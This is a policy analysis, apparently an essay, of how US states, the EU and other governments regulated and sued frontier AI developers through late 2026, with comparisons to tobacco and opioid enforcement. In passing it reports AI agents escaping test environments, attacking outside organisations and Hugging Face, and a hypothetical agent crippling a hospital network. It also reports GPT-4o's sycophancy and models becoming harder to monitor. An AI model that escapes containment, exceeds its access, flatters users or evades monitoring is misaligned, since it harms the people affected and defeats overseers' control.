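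### Penalties for broken procedures, and none for the harm

The state laws penalise failures of procedure. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* lists those that can lead to a fine in Illinois: not publishing a required document, making a prohibited misleading statement, skipping the audit, not reporting an incident and not following one's own framework. California's list is much the same but without the audit, and neither list includes causing an injury.

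Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue promises in its framework to stop any test in which an agent leaves its isolated environment. One Friday, staff see an agent leave and let the test run. Over the weekend, agents disable part of a hospital's network. A patient dies and the hospital loses $40 million. The company tells the authorities three weeks later. If all four laws were in force and covered the test, the result might be:

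| Law | What the developer did wrong | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Ignored its framework; reported late | $2 million |
| RAISE Act | Ignored its framework; reported late | $4 million, if the late report counts as a later violation |
| SB 315 | Ignored its framework; reported late | $4 million, on the same assumption |
| EU AI Act | Failed to reduce a systemic risk; reported late | $600 million |

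The three American penalties add up to $10 million, or 0.05% of the company's revenue. A court could find more violations, for instance if the company had also told the public that it was following its framework. But as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out, the law's penalties depend on how serious the violation is, so a judge could set a much lower sum.

Neither the hospital nor the patient's family would get any of this money. New York's and Illinois's laws expressly bar private suits under them, and California reserves its penalties for the attorney general, according to Wilson Sonsini. The family would have to sue for negligence under ordinary law. The framework could help their case, because American courts often let a jury treat a company's breach of its own safety rule as evidence of negligence.

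If the developer had followed a weak framework exactly and reported on time, the patient would still have died, and the state laws might impose no penalty. A company that promises less in its framework has fewer promises it can be penalized for breaking. The laws limit this problem by listing subjects that a framework must address, and New York's office could write more specific rules. Illinois's auditors will check whether a company kept its promises, but their audits will be less useful if the company promised very little.

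The EU's AI Act is somewhat different because it requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever their own frameworks say. If a developer broke its own framework, that would be evidence that it had failed in this duty. But any fine would go to the EU's budget, so European victims would also need to sue for compensation.

### Two complaints against OpenAI under SB 53

The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, has publicly accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 twice. The first accusation, in February 2026, concerned a coding model. According to *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI's safety report for the model, this was the company's first launch under its "High" category for cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable and chose the category as a precaution.

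OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards against deception and sabotage by models with high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said the company had released one such model without them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but admitted that its wording was "ambiguous". The company said it needed the safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and it believed this one could not.

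That is a plausible account of what OpenAI meant, but the company gave it in the model's safety report, not in the framework. SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If a court read the original wording as the Midas Project does, a clarification in another document would be a weak defence, though a judge might still hesitate to penalise a company for breaking an unclear promise.

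In September the Midas Project made a simpler accusation about OpenAI's Astra models. It said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). An investigator can check this more easily, because the main question is whether the documents exist and when OpenAI published them.

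California's attorney general is not known to have responded publicly to either accusation. The attorney general said in September that the office was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law more broadly, so it may be examining both accusations without announcing it. SB 53 gives outside groups no right to force a decision.

### The EU AI Office's first four months

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and uses formal powers if the dialogues do not settle its concerns, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can then demand information, test a model, require a developer to reduce a risk or, in serious cases, restrict or recall the model. Refusing a demand for information is itself grounds for a fine, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models,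 block market access*.

The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining these powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It asked selected developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separate requests about copyright went to more than 30 companies, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

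The Commission's tone sharpened as more incidents came to light. On 11 September its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin (2026)) relays a Euronews account that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over some documents about their agents' attacks, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. In Anthropic's case, a model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

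According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing unnamed sources, that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By 6 December, the AI Office had announced no investigation, finding or fine over either company's incidents.

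### Does the AI Act cover an escape from a test?

The first obstacle to a case against either developer would be the Act's exemption for research, testing and development of a model before the company puts it on the market. Because of this exemption, lawyers doubt that the Act covers agents that escaped during testing, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same question.

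The Commission has some counterarguments. Bloomberg's sources said it could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. The attack on Hugging Face also involved several OpenAI models, including the unreleased one, and the exemption would be hard to apply to any that were already on sale in Europe. The Act also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but that phrase refers to deliberate trials outside a laboratory, so an accidental escape does not fit it well.

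OpenAI could also argue that it cannot be fined for what happened in July. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August 2026, after the attack, and EU law forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the conduct. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that the same weaknesses continued into August.

The AI Office has plenty of time to build such a case. Draft procedural rules would restart the five-year time limit on fines whenever the office took one of six investigative steps, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). But it may not have enough staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least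 160 people for this work by 2030. In an open letter described by Uuk, Pour Demain and other groups also pointed out that the strictest duties rely on developers' own declarations, which the groups want the EU to be able to check.

### The federal campaign against state AI laws

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, as IAPP describes. The department set up an AI Litigation Task Force the next month to bring the cases. In April 2026, the department joined xAI's suit against a Colorado law on discrimination by automated systems, and Colorado replaced the law in May. The original law concerned decisions about things like jobs and loans, so the case is a poor guide to how SB 53 would fare in court.

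An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The task force has to persuade a judge that the statute conflicts with the Constitution or a federal law, and Congress has not passed a general AI law. One constitutional argument is that a state may not unduly burden commerce between states. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms were outside California.

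A free speech challenge to SB 53 may be stronger. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social networks to report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. SB 53 also requires companies to publish information, but about their safety practices. Those are less contentious than definitions of hate speech, so California has a better chance of defending SB 53.

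Congress could override the state laws directly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and an attempt to add preemption to that year's defence bill also failed. Congress had not passed a preemption law by early December 2026. Pending bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January.

According to surveys cited by Uuk, voters' concerns about AI and data centres helped the Democrats win both chambers in November 2026. The party is unlikely to give up the state laws without federal safety rules in return, and Trump could veto rules he considered too strict. A compromise could borrow from Illinois. DLA Piper (2026) describes a proposal for the federal government to license and oversee the organisations that would audit large developers.

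### One national rule or several state ones

Supporters of a single national rule say developers should not have to follow a different law in each state. From January, a company that loses control of an agent may have to report it to New York and Illinois within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. Developers cannot easily train a separate model for each state, so the strictest state could set the rule for the country. Crowell says the three states' laws apply to "any major frontier developer in the world". Federal agencies also have classified information about weapons and cyberattacks that state officials lack.

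The states can answer that their laws are already very similar and that there is no federal statute to replace them. The White House accord that developers signed in September is voluntary. New York can also accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reports, according to Davis Polk, and doing so would remove some of the duplication. For these three laws, the states have the better argument, because a developer should be able to meet most of the requirements with one well-prepared framework. Their argument would weaken if many more states passed laws with conflicting technical standards.

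Not all developers want weaker state laws. OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53, and an expert told Fortune (2026) that this might help the company keep its lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold exempts smaller firms from its main duties, but a stricter law might not include that threshold.

### Whether consumer and tort law would survive

Most of the government suits against OpenAI were brought under general laws, so the wording of any federal statute would affect them more than what happens to SB 53. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress let states enforce general laws against AI developers, including those on fraud, consumer protection and children. It also recommended that Congress bar states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models.

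Under such a law, the eight states' claims that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT deceptively would probably survive. California's nuisance claim would be more at risk. Although nuisance is general law, the state is asking a judge to change how OpenAI tests its models, and OpenAI could call that regulation of AI development. In the Florida shooting case, OpenAI could also invoke the protection against liability for other people's crimes, though a court might decide that compensating victims is not the same as penalising a developer.

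A federal statute might block some tort suits even if it explicitly preserves tort law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a federal car-safety statute said that complying with its standards did not exempt anyone from liability under common law. The Supreme Court still blocked a suit over a missing airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held that a federal ban on state "requirements" for medical devices that differ from federal ones blocked many suits by injured patients.

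The Court reached the opposite result in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), allowing a patient to sue over a drug's federally approved warning label because the maker could have strengthened the warning without breaking federal law. By that reasoning, a federal law that only required developers to publish frameworks would still allow most negligence claims, since a company could take more care than it promised in its framework. But a law that let developers choose among approved ways of containing a model could block claims that they should have chosen a safer one.

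## Why action came late and reached few companies

Governments moved against AI developers fairly quickly compared with their action on tobacco, opioids and social media. Florida sued OpenAI 42 months after ChatGPT's launch, whereas the first state suit over the cost of smoking came 30 years after the US government's official warning about cigarettes. The American AI suits came when they did mainly because deaths linked to chatbots became widely known in 2025 and because the Meta litigation gave states a case to copy. In Europe, the timing owes more to slow procedure and a dispute over jurisdiction. OpenAI faces most of the suits partly because of its size and partly because its models were involved in the best-known deaths and the largest known attack.

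### How long each government took

The length of the delay depends heavily on where the count starts.

| Starting point | First enforcement action | Delay | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT data leak, 20 March 2023 | Italy's ban, 30 March 2023 | 10 days | Ban lifted in April 2023; later fine annulled |
| Flood of Grok images, late December 2025 | Indonesia's block, 10 January 2026 | About 2 weeks | Block lifted after promises from X |
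| The same | Virginia's and Oregon's suits, 23 November 2026 | About 11 months | Pending |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | California's suit, 16 November 2026 | About 4 months | Pending |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting, 10 February 2026 | British Columbia's suit, 21 September 2026 | About 7 months | Pending |
| Florida State University shooting, 17 April 2025 | Florida's suit, 1 June 2026 | About 13 months | Pending |
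| ChatGPT's launch, 30 November 2022 | Florida's suit, the first by a US state | 42 months | Pending |

Bans and blocks were the quickest actions, but the cases that began with them were still slow to finish. Italy took ten days to ban ChatGPT and another 19 months to fine OpenAI, and a court annulled the fine 16 months after that.

The 42-month figure is a little unfair to Florida, because its complaint concentrates on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, about two years before the state sued. But by the time Florida became the first American state to sue, OpenAI had already retired the model from ChatGPT, in February 2026. Cigarettes, by contrast, changed little in the decades before the states sued over them.

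### Cigarettes, opioids and social media

| Product | Launch | Prominent public warning | First state suit over the harm | Largest settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | Long before 1900 | Surgeon General's report, January 1964 | Mississippi, May 1994 | November 1998 |
| OxyContin, an opioid painkiller | 1996 | A federal prosecutor's letter to doctors in Maine, February 2000 | West Virginia, June 2001 | National opioid settlements announced in July 2021 |
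| Instagram | October 2010 | Leak of Meta's internal research, September 2021 | 42 attorneys general, October 2023 | August 2026 |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | First family's suit over a suicide, August 2025 | Florida, June 2026 | None |

ChatGPT has the shortest delay from launch to lawsuit and the shortest from warning to lawsuit, at about nine months. Which warning to count from is debatable in each case, but no reasonable choice would make AI enforcement look slow compared with tobacco enforcement.

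Smokers had been suing cigarette makers since 1954 and had won almost nothing. *Tobacco Litigation Trials* recounts how Mississippi's attorney general, Michael Moore, and his allies saw that states could sue over the huge sums they were spending on sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. The early state suits still seemed unlikely to succeed. According to EBSCO's *Tobacco industry settlement*, states had to prove that smoking had caused the illnesses and that smokers had not known the danger, and cigarette makers argued that tobacco taxes had already covered the cost. Florida passed a law in 1994 that barred those defences. According to Leckrone's *Mississippi Settles Lawsuit with Cigarette Makers* (2023), Mississippi reached the first settlement on 3 July 1997, and its case prompted settlements worth $246 billion in all.

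The opioid cases show that a government's first legal action can be a poor measure of its response. West Virginia sued OxyContin's maker, Purdue Pharma, only five and a half years after the drug's launch, and settled in 2004 for $10 million. A Purdue company pleaded guilty to a federal crime in 2007. OxyContin sales still kept growing for several years, and the big national settlements came a quarter of a century after the launch.

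State lawsuits over tobacco and social media took about the same time to settle. Mississippi settled its tobacco case 38 months after suing, and the states suing Meta settled after 34. At that pace, Florida's case against OpenAI would end in the spring or summer of 2029.

These comparisons make AI enforcement look better than it should, because people remember all three industries as failures of regulation. Governments act much faster where a product needs official approval. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second crash, in March 2019, and other countries had already done so. No American agency had a similar power over ChatGPT. ChatGPT also reached hundreds of millions of people far sooner than OxyContin or Instagram could have, so each month of delay exposed more people.

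### Whether the law was the obstacle

Part of the explanation is that, in some cases, no law fitted a general-purpose chatbot. Ofcom could not investigate illegal images that people made privately in the standalone Grok app, and European lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers agents that escape from a test. Product liability was uncertain until at least May 2025, when a federal judge in Florida treated a companion chatbot's design as a product.

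But the explanation does not fit most of the American suits. The states that sued OpenAI used consumer-protection laws that were decades old when ChatGPT appeared, so they did not need a new law like Florida's 1994 tobacco statute. A state could have brought a deception case under the same consumer-protection laws in 2023.

However, it would have had less of OpenAI's marketing to quote. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview with warnings about errors, and only much later assured parents that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default." The states' case therefore became stronger as OpenAI made more ambitious claims in its marketing.

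Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, readily found rules that applied to ChatGPT, but it lost its case because the court held that Ireland had jurisdiction.

### Staff, money and unpaid fines

Regulators have small budgets compared with the companies they investigate. Congress gave the FTC about $426 million for 2024 to police scams, mergers and privacy across the American economy. OpenAI's revenue in 2023 was more than twice that. Ireland's data-protection regulator, which leads European privacy cases against OpenAI, Meta and X, had less than €30 million in 2024. These small budgets probably help explain why investigations take years.

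Limited staffing explains less about who acts first. Italy's privacy authority is also small, yet it issued an urgent order in ten days. In the United States, states have made up for limited staff by hiring private lawyers, as Mississippi did against the cigarette makers. The eight states that sued OpenAI together share outside lawyers, and Texas hired Tony Buzbee, who had defended its attorney general, Ken Paxton, in his 2023 impeachment, Klibanoff reports. California did not need to hire outside lawyers. Its complaint lists eight of the state's own lawyers below Attorney General Bonta, and that team had the suit ready within about four months of the attack. Staffing therefore seems to matter, though one well-staffed office is weak evidence.

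Collecting fines from foreign companies is harder still. The British regulator Ofcom told a House of Lords committee in a letter, *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), that it had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and their payments came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total. Some of the others had deliberately organised themselves to avoid enforcement, for example by incorporating in countries that require little corporate disclosure.

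Those figures are weak evidence about OpenAI, Google or Meta, because Ofcom's early cases mostly concerned small foreign sites and Griffiths expects large firms to be more likely to pay. The biggest technology companies typically have British assets, which makes recovering a fine "relatively straightforward". Ofcom gets a court judgment and sends bailiffs. The difficulty of collecting fines is a much better explanation for the lack of fines on DeepSeek. It told Italy that it did not operate there, so blocking its service was more practical than fining it.

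Ofcom's lack of quick powers matters more for Grok. Griffiths points out that even an interim order to disrupt a service has to go through a court and needs almost as much evidence as a full one. The letter suggests that Parliament consider letting Ofcom itself order companies to act in urgent cases. With that power, Ofcom might have been able to order changes to Grok in the first days of January 2026, while X was still deciding what to do.

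### Governments as promoters and customers of AI

Governments have also wanted their AI industries to grow. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review cases that might burden innovation, and the EU postponed some duties under its AI Act. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a safety bill that would have let the attorney general sue developers over catastrophic harm. He began his veto message by noting that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

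Many of these governments also buy from AI developers, and a government that depends on a supplier has a reason not to damage it. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for a dollar.

This explanation fits the FTC's record in 2025 fairly well, since the agency cited the Action Plan when it cancelled its order against Rytr. It fits poorly with the preceding 18 months, when President Biden's appointees led the agency. They were willing to sue large technology companies and demanded information from OpenAI in July 2023, but they left office without bringing a case against OpenAI. There is also no public evidence that the agency dropped a case against a frontier developer to protect the industry.

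Supplying the Pentagon did not protect Anthropic either. The two disagreed over what the military could do with Claude, and the Pentagon responded with the harshest federal action taken against any American developer.

The states are the clearest exception. Most elect their attorney general separately from the governor, so an attorney general can sue an industry that the governor is trying to attract. None of the eight states that sued together is home to a frontier developer, though several host large data centres. California also sued, although it has more to lose from a weaker AI industry than any other state.

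In Europe, the evidence that enthusiasm for innovation has made privacy authorities cautious is mostly suspicion. The Cross-Border Data Forum commentary raises the possibility that this enthusiasm has "quietly reached" them, but it also suggests that their caution could be due to procedure or the difficulty of applying old rules to new systems. Ireland took over many of the ChatGPT cases in 2024, so procedure is the simpler explanation for the other authorities' silence.

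### When the harm became visible

The timing of the suits best fits the last explanation, that serious and visible harm is recent. Adam Raine's suicide and the Florida State University shooting both happened in April 2025. The flood of Grok images came that December, the Tumbler Ridge shooting in February 2026 and the attack on Hugging Face in July. Each American or Canadian government that sued could point to a recent event the public already knew about, except in the October suits, which drew on many incidents.

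Private suits helped make the harm visible. By June 2026, people had filed more than 20 suits against OpenAI over deaths, emotional dependency and delusions, and a California court had just combined 12 of them, according to The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. The suits gave the states names, dates and chat logs that an attorney general would otherwise have had to find.

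Still, visible harm did not always bring a prompt response. Sewell Setzer died in February 2024, and his mother sued the maker of Character.AI that October. Kentucky sued the company 15 months later, on 8 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Italy, by contrast, acted in 2023 over a small data leak and the risk to children, before anyone had connected ChatGPT to a death there.

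Many attorneys general were still suing Meta, which probably accounts for some of that wait. When the trial opened in August 2026, the attorneys general of California, Colorado and New Jersey compared Meta's conduct to that of the tobacco companies (MLex, 2026). Meta settled with 52 attorneys general on 26 August. That day, Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser said that AI chatbots "pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*). The eight states sued OpenAI seven weeks later.

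Similarly, in the year before Texas sued OpenAI, it sued or settled with Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and Roblox under its consumer-protection laws, according to Klibanoff. Meta's settlement and the other social media cases can't explain California's suit over the Hugging Face attack, because none of them was a real precedent for it.

### Why nearly every suit names OpenAI

Since June 2026, governments have filed 15 known suits over what a frontier developer's models did. Thirteen are against OpenAI, and the other two, filed by Virginia and Oregon, concern Grok. Even if the eight coordinated suits count as one case and the two similar Grok suits as another, OpenAI is the defendant in six of the seven cases.

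| Developer | Government suits over its models | Other official action |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Twelve US states and British Columbia | Italy's ban and annulled fine; a small fine in South Korea; FTC and EU demands |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Virginia and Oregon | Investigations in Europe and California; temporary blocks in Asia |
| Anthropic | None known | Exclusion from Pentagon contracts; FTC and EU demands |
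| Google | None known over Gemini | A French fine partly over AI training; Irish and EU investigations |
| Meta | None known that is mainly about its AI | A pause in training in Europe; competition cases over WhatsApp |
| DeepSeek | None known | Blocked in Italy; downloads suspended for a time in South Korea |

ChatGPT's popularity partly explains why the suits have reached few companies. Levy reports that the October complaints put its share of the American market at nearly half. A product with that many users will be involved in more tragedies than its rivals, even if it is no more dangerous. But market share can't be the full explanation, because other companies would then face about half of the suits.

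The attorneys general knew about the other companies. In August 2025, 44 of them signed a letter telling AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, that they would "use every facet of our authority" to protect children (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). The same companies received the December letter on flattering chatbots, according to the recipient list published by the Iowa Attorney General.

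OpenAI gave governments more material for a legal case than most of those companies did. It advertised ChatGPT to families, and former employees had publicly criticised its safety testing. OpenAI also published damaging facts about itself, including GPT-4o's sycophancy and the warnings before the Hugging Face attack. Bernard and Hendrix note that the October complaints cite those admissions.

Anthropic also disclosed that a model had broken into outside organisations during tests. It received demands from the FTC and the European Commission but no suit. The known harm was smaller, and Anthropic requires users of its consumer chatbot to be 18 or over, which makes it harder to bring the claims about children that appear in most of the state cases. Disclosure alone does not seem to lead to a suit, though it makes one easier to draft. If governments sued only the companies that published their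 failures, developers would learn to publish less. Mandatory incident reports reduce that problem by requiring rivals to disclose as well.

It is harder to explain why Google has faced little government action, since it offers Gemini to children, including some under 13 with a parent's permission. In December 2026, parents from eight states sued to remove Gemini from Google's classroom products, saying that the company in effect forces pupils to use it (Mion, 2026, *Parents file lawsuit seeking to block Google's AI tools in school systems*). No state is known to have joined the suit. The most likely reason is that fewer well-known deaths involve Gemini.

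European authorities have focused less on OpenAI. In March 2024 France's competition authority fined Google €250 million, partly because it had trained Bard, Gemini's predecessor, on news articles without telling the publishers. Google did not contest the facts. That September Ireland opened a privacy inquiry into another Google model, and in December 2025 the European Commission began investigating how the company uses publishers' content for AI. These cases receive less attention than the American suits because they concern copyright fees, data and competition rather than deaths.

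Meta's chatbots have also drawn official attention, mostly as part of disputes about its social networks. PPC Land's *US attorneys general target AI companies for child safety failures* reports that in August 2025 Brazil gave Meta 72 hours to remove sexual chatbots with childlike personas. New Mexico's case against Meta includes internal documents about AI companions. The state alleges that Mark Zuckerberg approved access for minors after safety staff had warned that the companions could engage in sexual interactions, according to International Business Times UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*. Meta denies the claims. A state that is already suing Meta over Instagram has little reason to sue separately over its chatbots.

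Chinese developers are difficult to sue but easier to block. In June 2025, Berlin's privacy commissioner took a different approach, reporting DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content so that they would consider removing it from their German stores. This approach puts pressure on companies that have offices and assets in Europe.

Politics may explain why Texas targeted OpenAI, since Elon Musk is funding Paxton's campaign. Klibanoff notes that the state has taken no action against Musk. Texas has also made one of the most demanding requests, asking for a court-appointed evaluator to approve OpenAI's new models. But rivalry between Musk and OpenAI cannot explain the suits by Democrats in Arizona, California and Oregon, and Oregon has sued Musk's companies too.

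The work needed to prepare a case probably widened the gap. Once lawyers had written a detailed complaint about OpenAI, other states could adapt it with little effort, whereas a case against Google would have to start almost from nothing. The concentration of legal action on OpenAI is therefore weak evidence that its products are worse than its competitors'.

### Whether restraint was right

The best argument for holding back is that companies changed their products without a ruling. OpenAI, Meta and X changed their services in Europe under pressure from privacy regulators. In the United States, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, while several families were suing it and before Kentucky sued. The company settled five cases in January 2026, The Next Web reports. Some other chatbot companies changed their practices to prepare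 for possible investigations, according to Bloomberg Law. Private suits can also compensate the people who were hurt, which a penalty paid to the state does not.

A mistaken penalty can do harm. In 2023 nobody knew how reliably a developer could stop a chatbot from giving dangerous answers, and a court that set an impossible standard might have kept useful products off the market or discouraged smaller competitors. In the Rytr case, an agency punished a company over its tool without showing that the tool had injured anyone. An early defeat would also have weakened governments' later cases, because developers could have cited it for years.

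The counterargument is that other companies learn very little from a private settlement. Character.AI's settlement ended the Setzer case before an appeals court could decide whether a chatbot is a product. Italy's case ended without a ruling on whether developers may train models on people's data under "legitimate interest". European regulators have issued guidance instead, which Li and colleagues compare across several jurisdictions in a 2026 article in *International Data Privacy Law*. The Cross-Border Data Forum commentary, which cites that article, notes a widening gap between the amount of guidance and the very small number of formal decisions. Developers who follow the guidance still can't be sure that a court would agree with it.

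Both sides have a point. The danger of punishing an immature technology comes mostly from large penalties, but a government can seek a court ruling or a narrow order without demanding billions. Caution about fines was reasonable in 2023. It is harder to justify leaving basic questions, such as whether a company may train on personal data or must check a child's age, without a binding answer for three and a half years.

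Settlements can set rules for a whole industry if enough companies join them. The four largest cigarette makers signed the 1998 agreement with 52 state and territory attorneys general, and more than 45 tobacco companies eventually joined it, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. The companies agreed to limit their advertising and to make payments that raised the price of cigarettes. Meta's settlement binds only Meta, though Levy reports that the company quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. OpenAI has asked for policies that cover the whole industry, and the states could respond by offering a settlement that its rivals could join.
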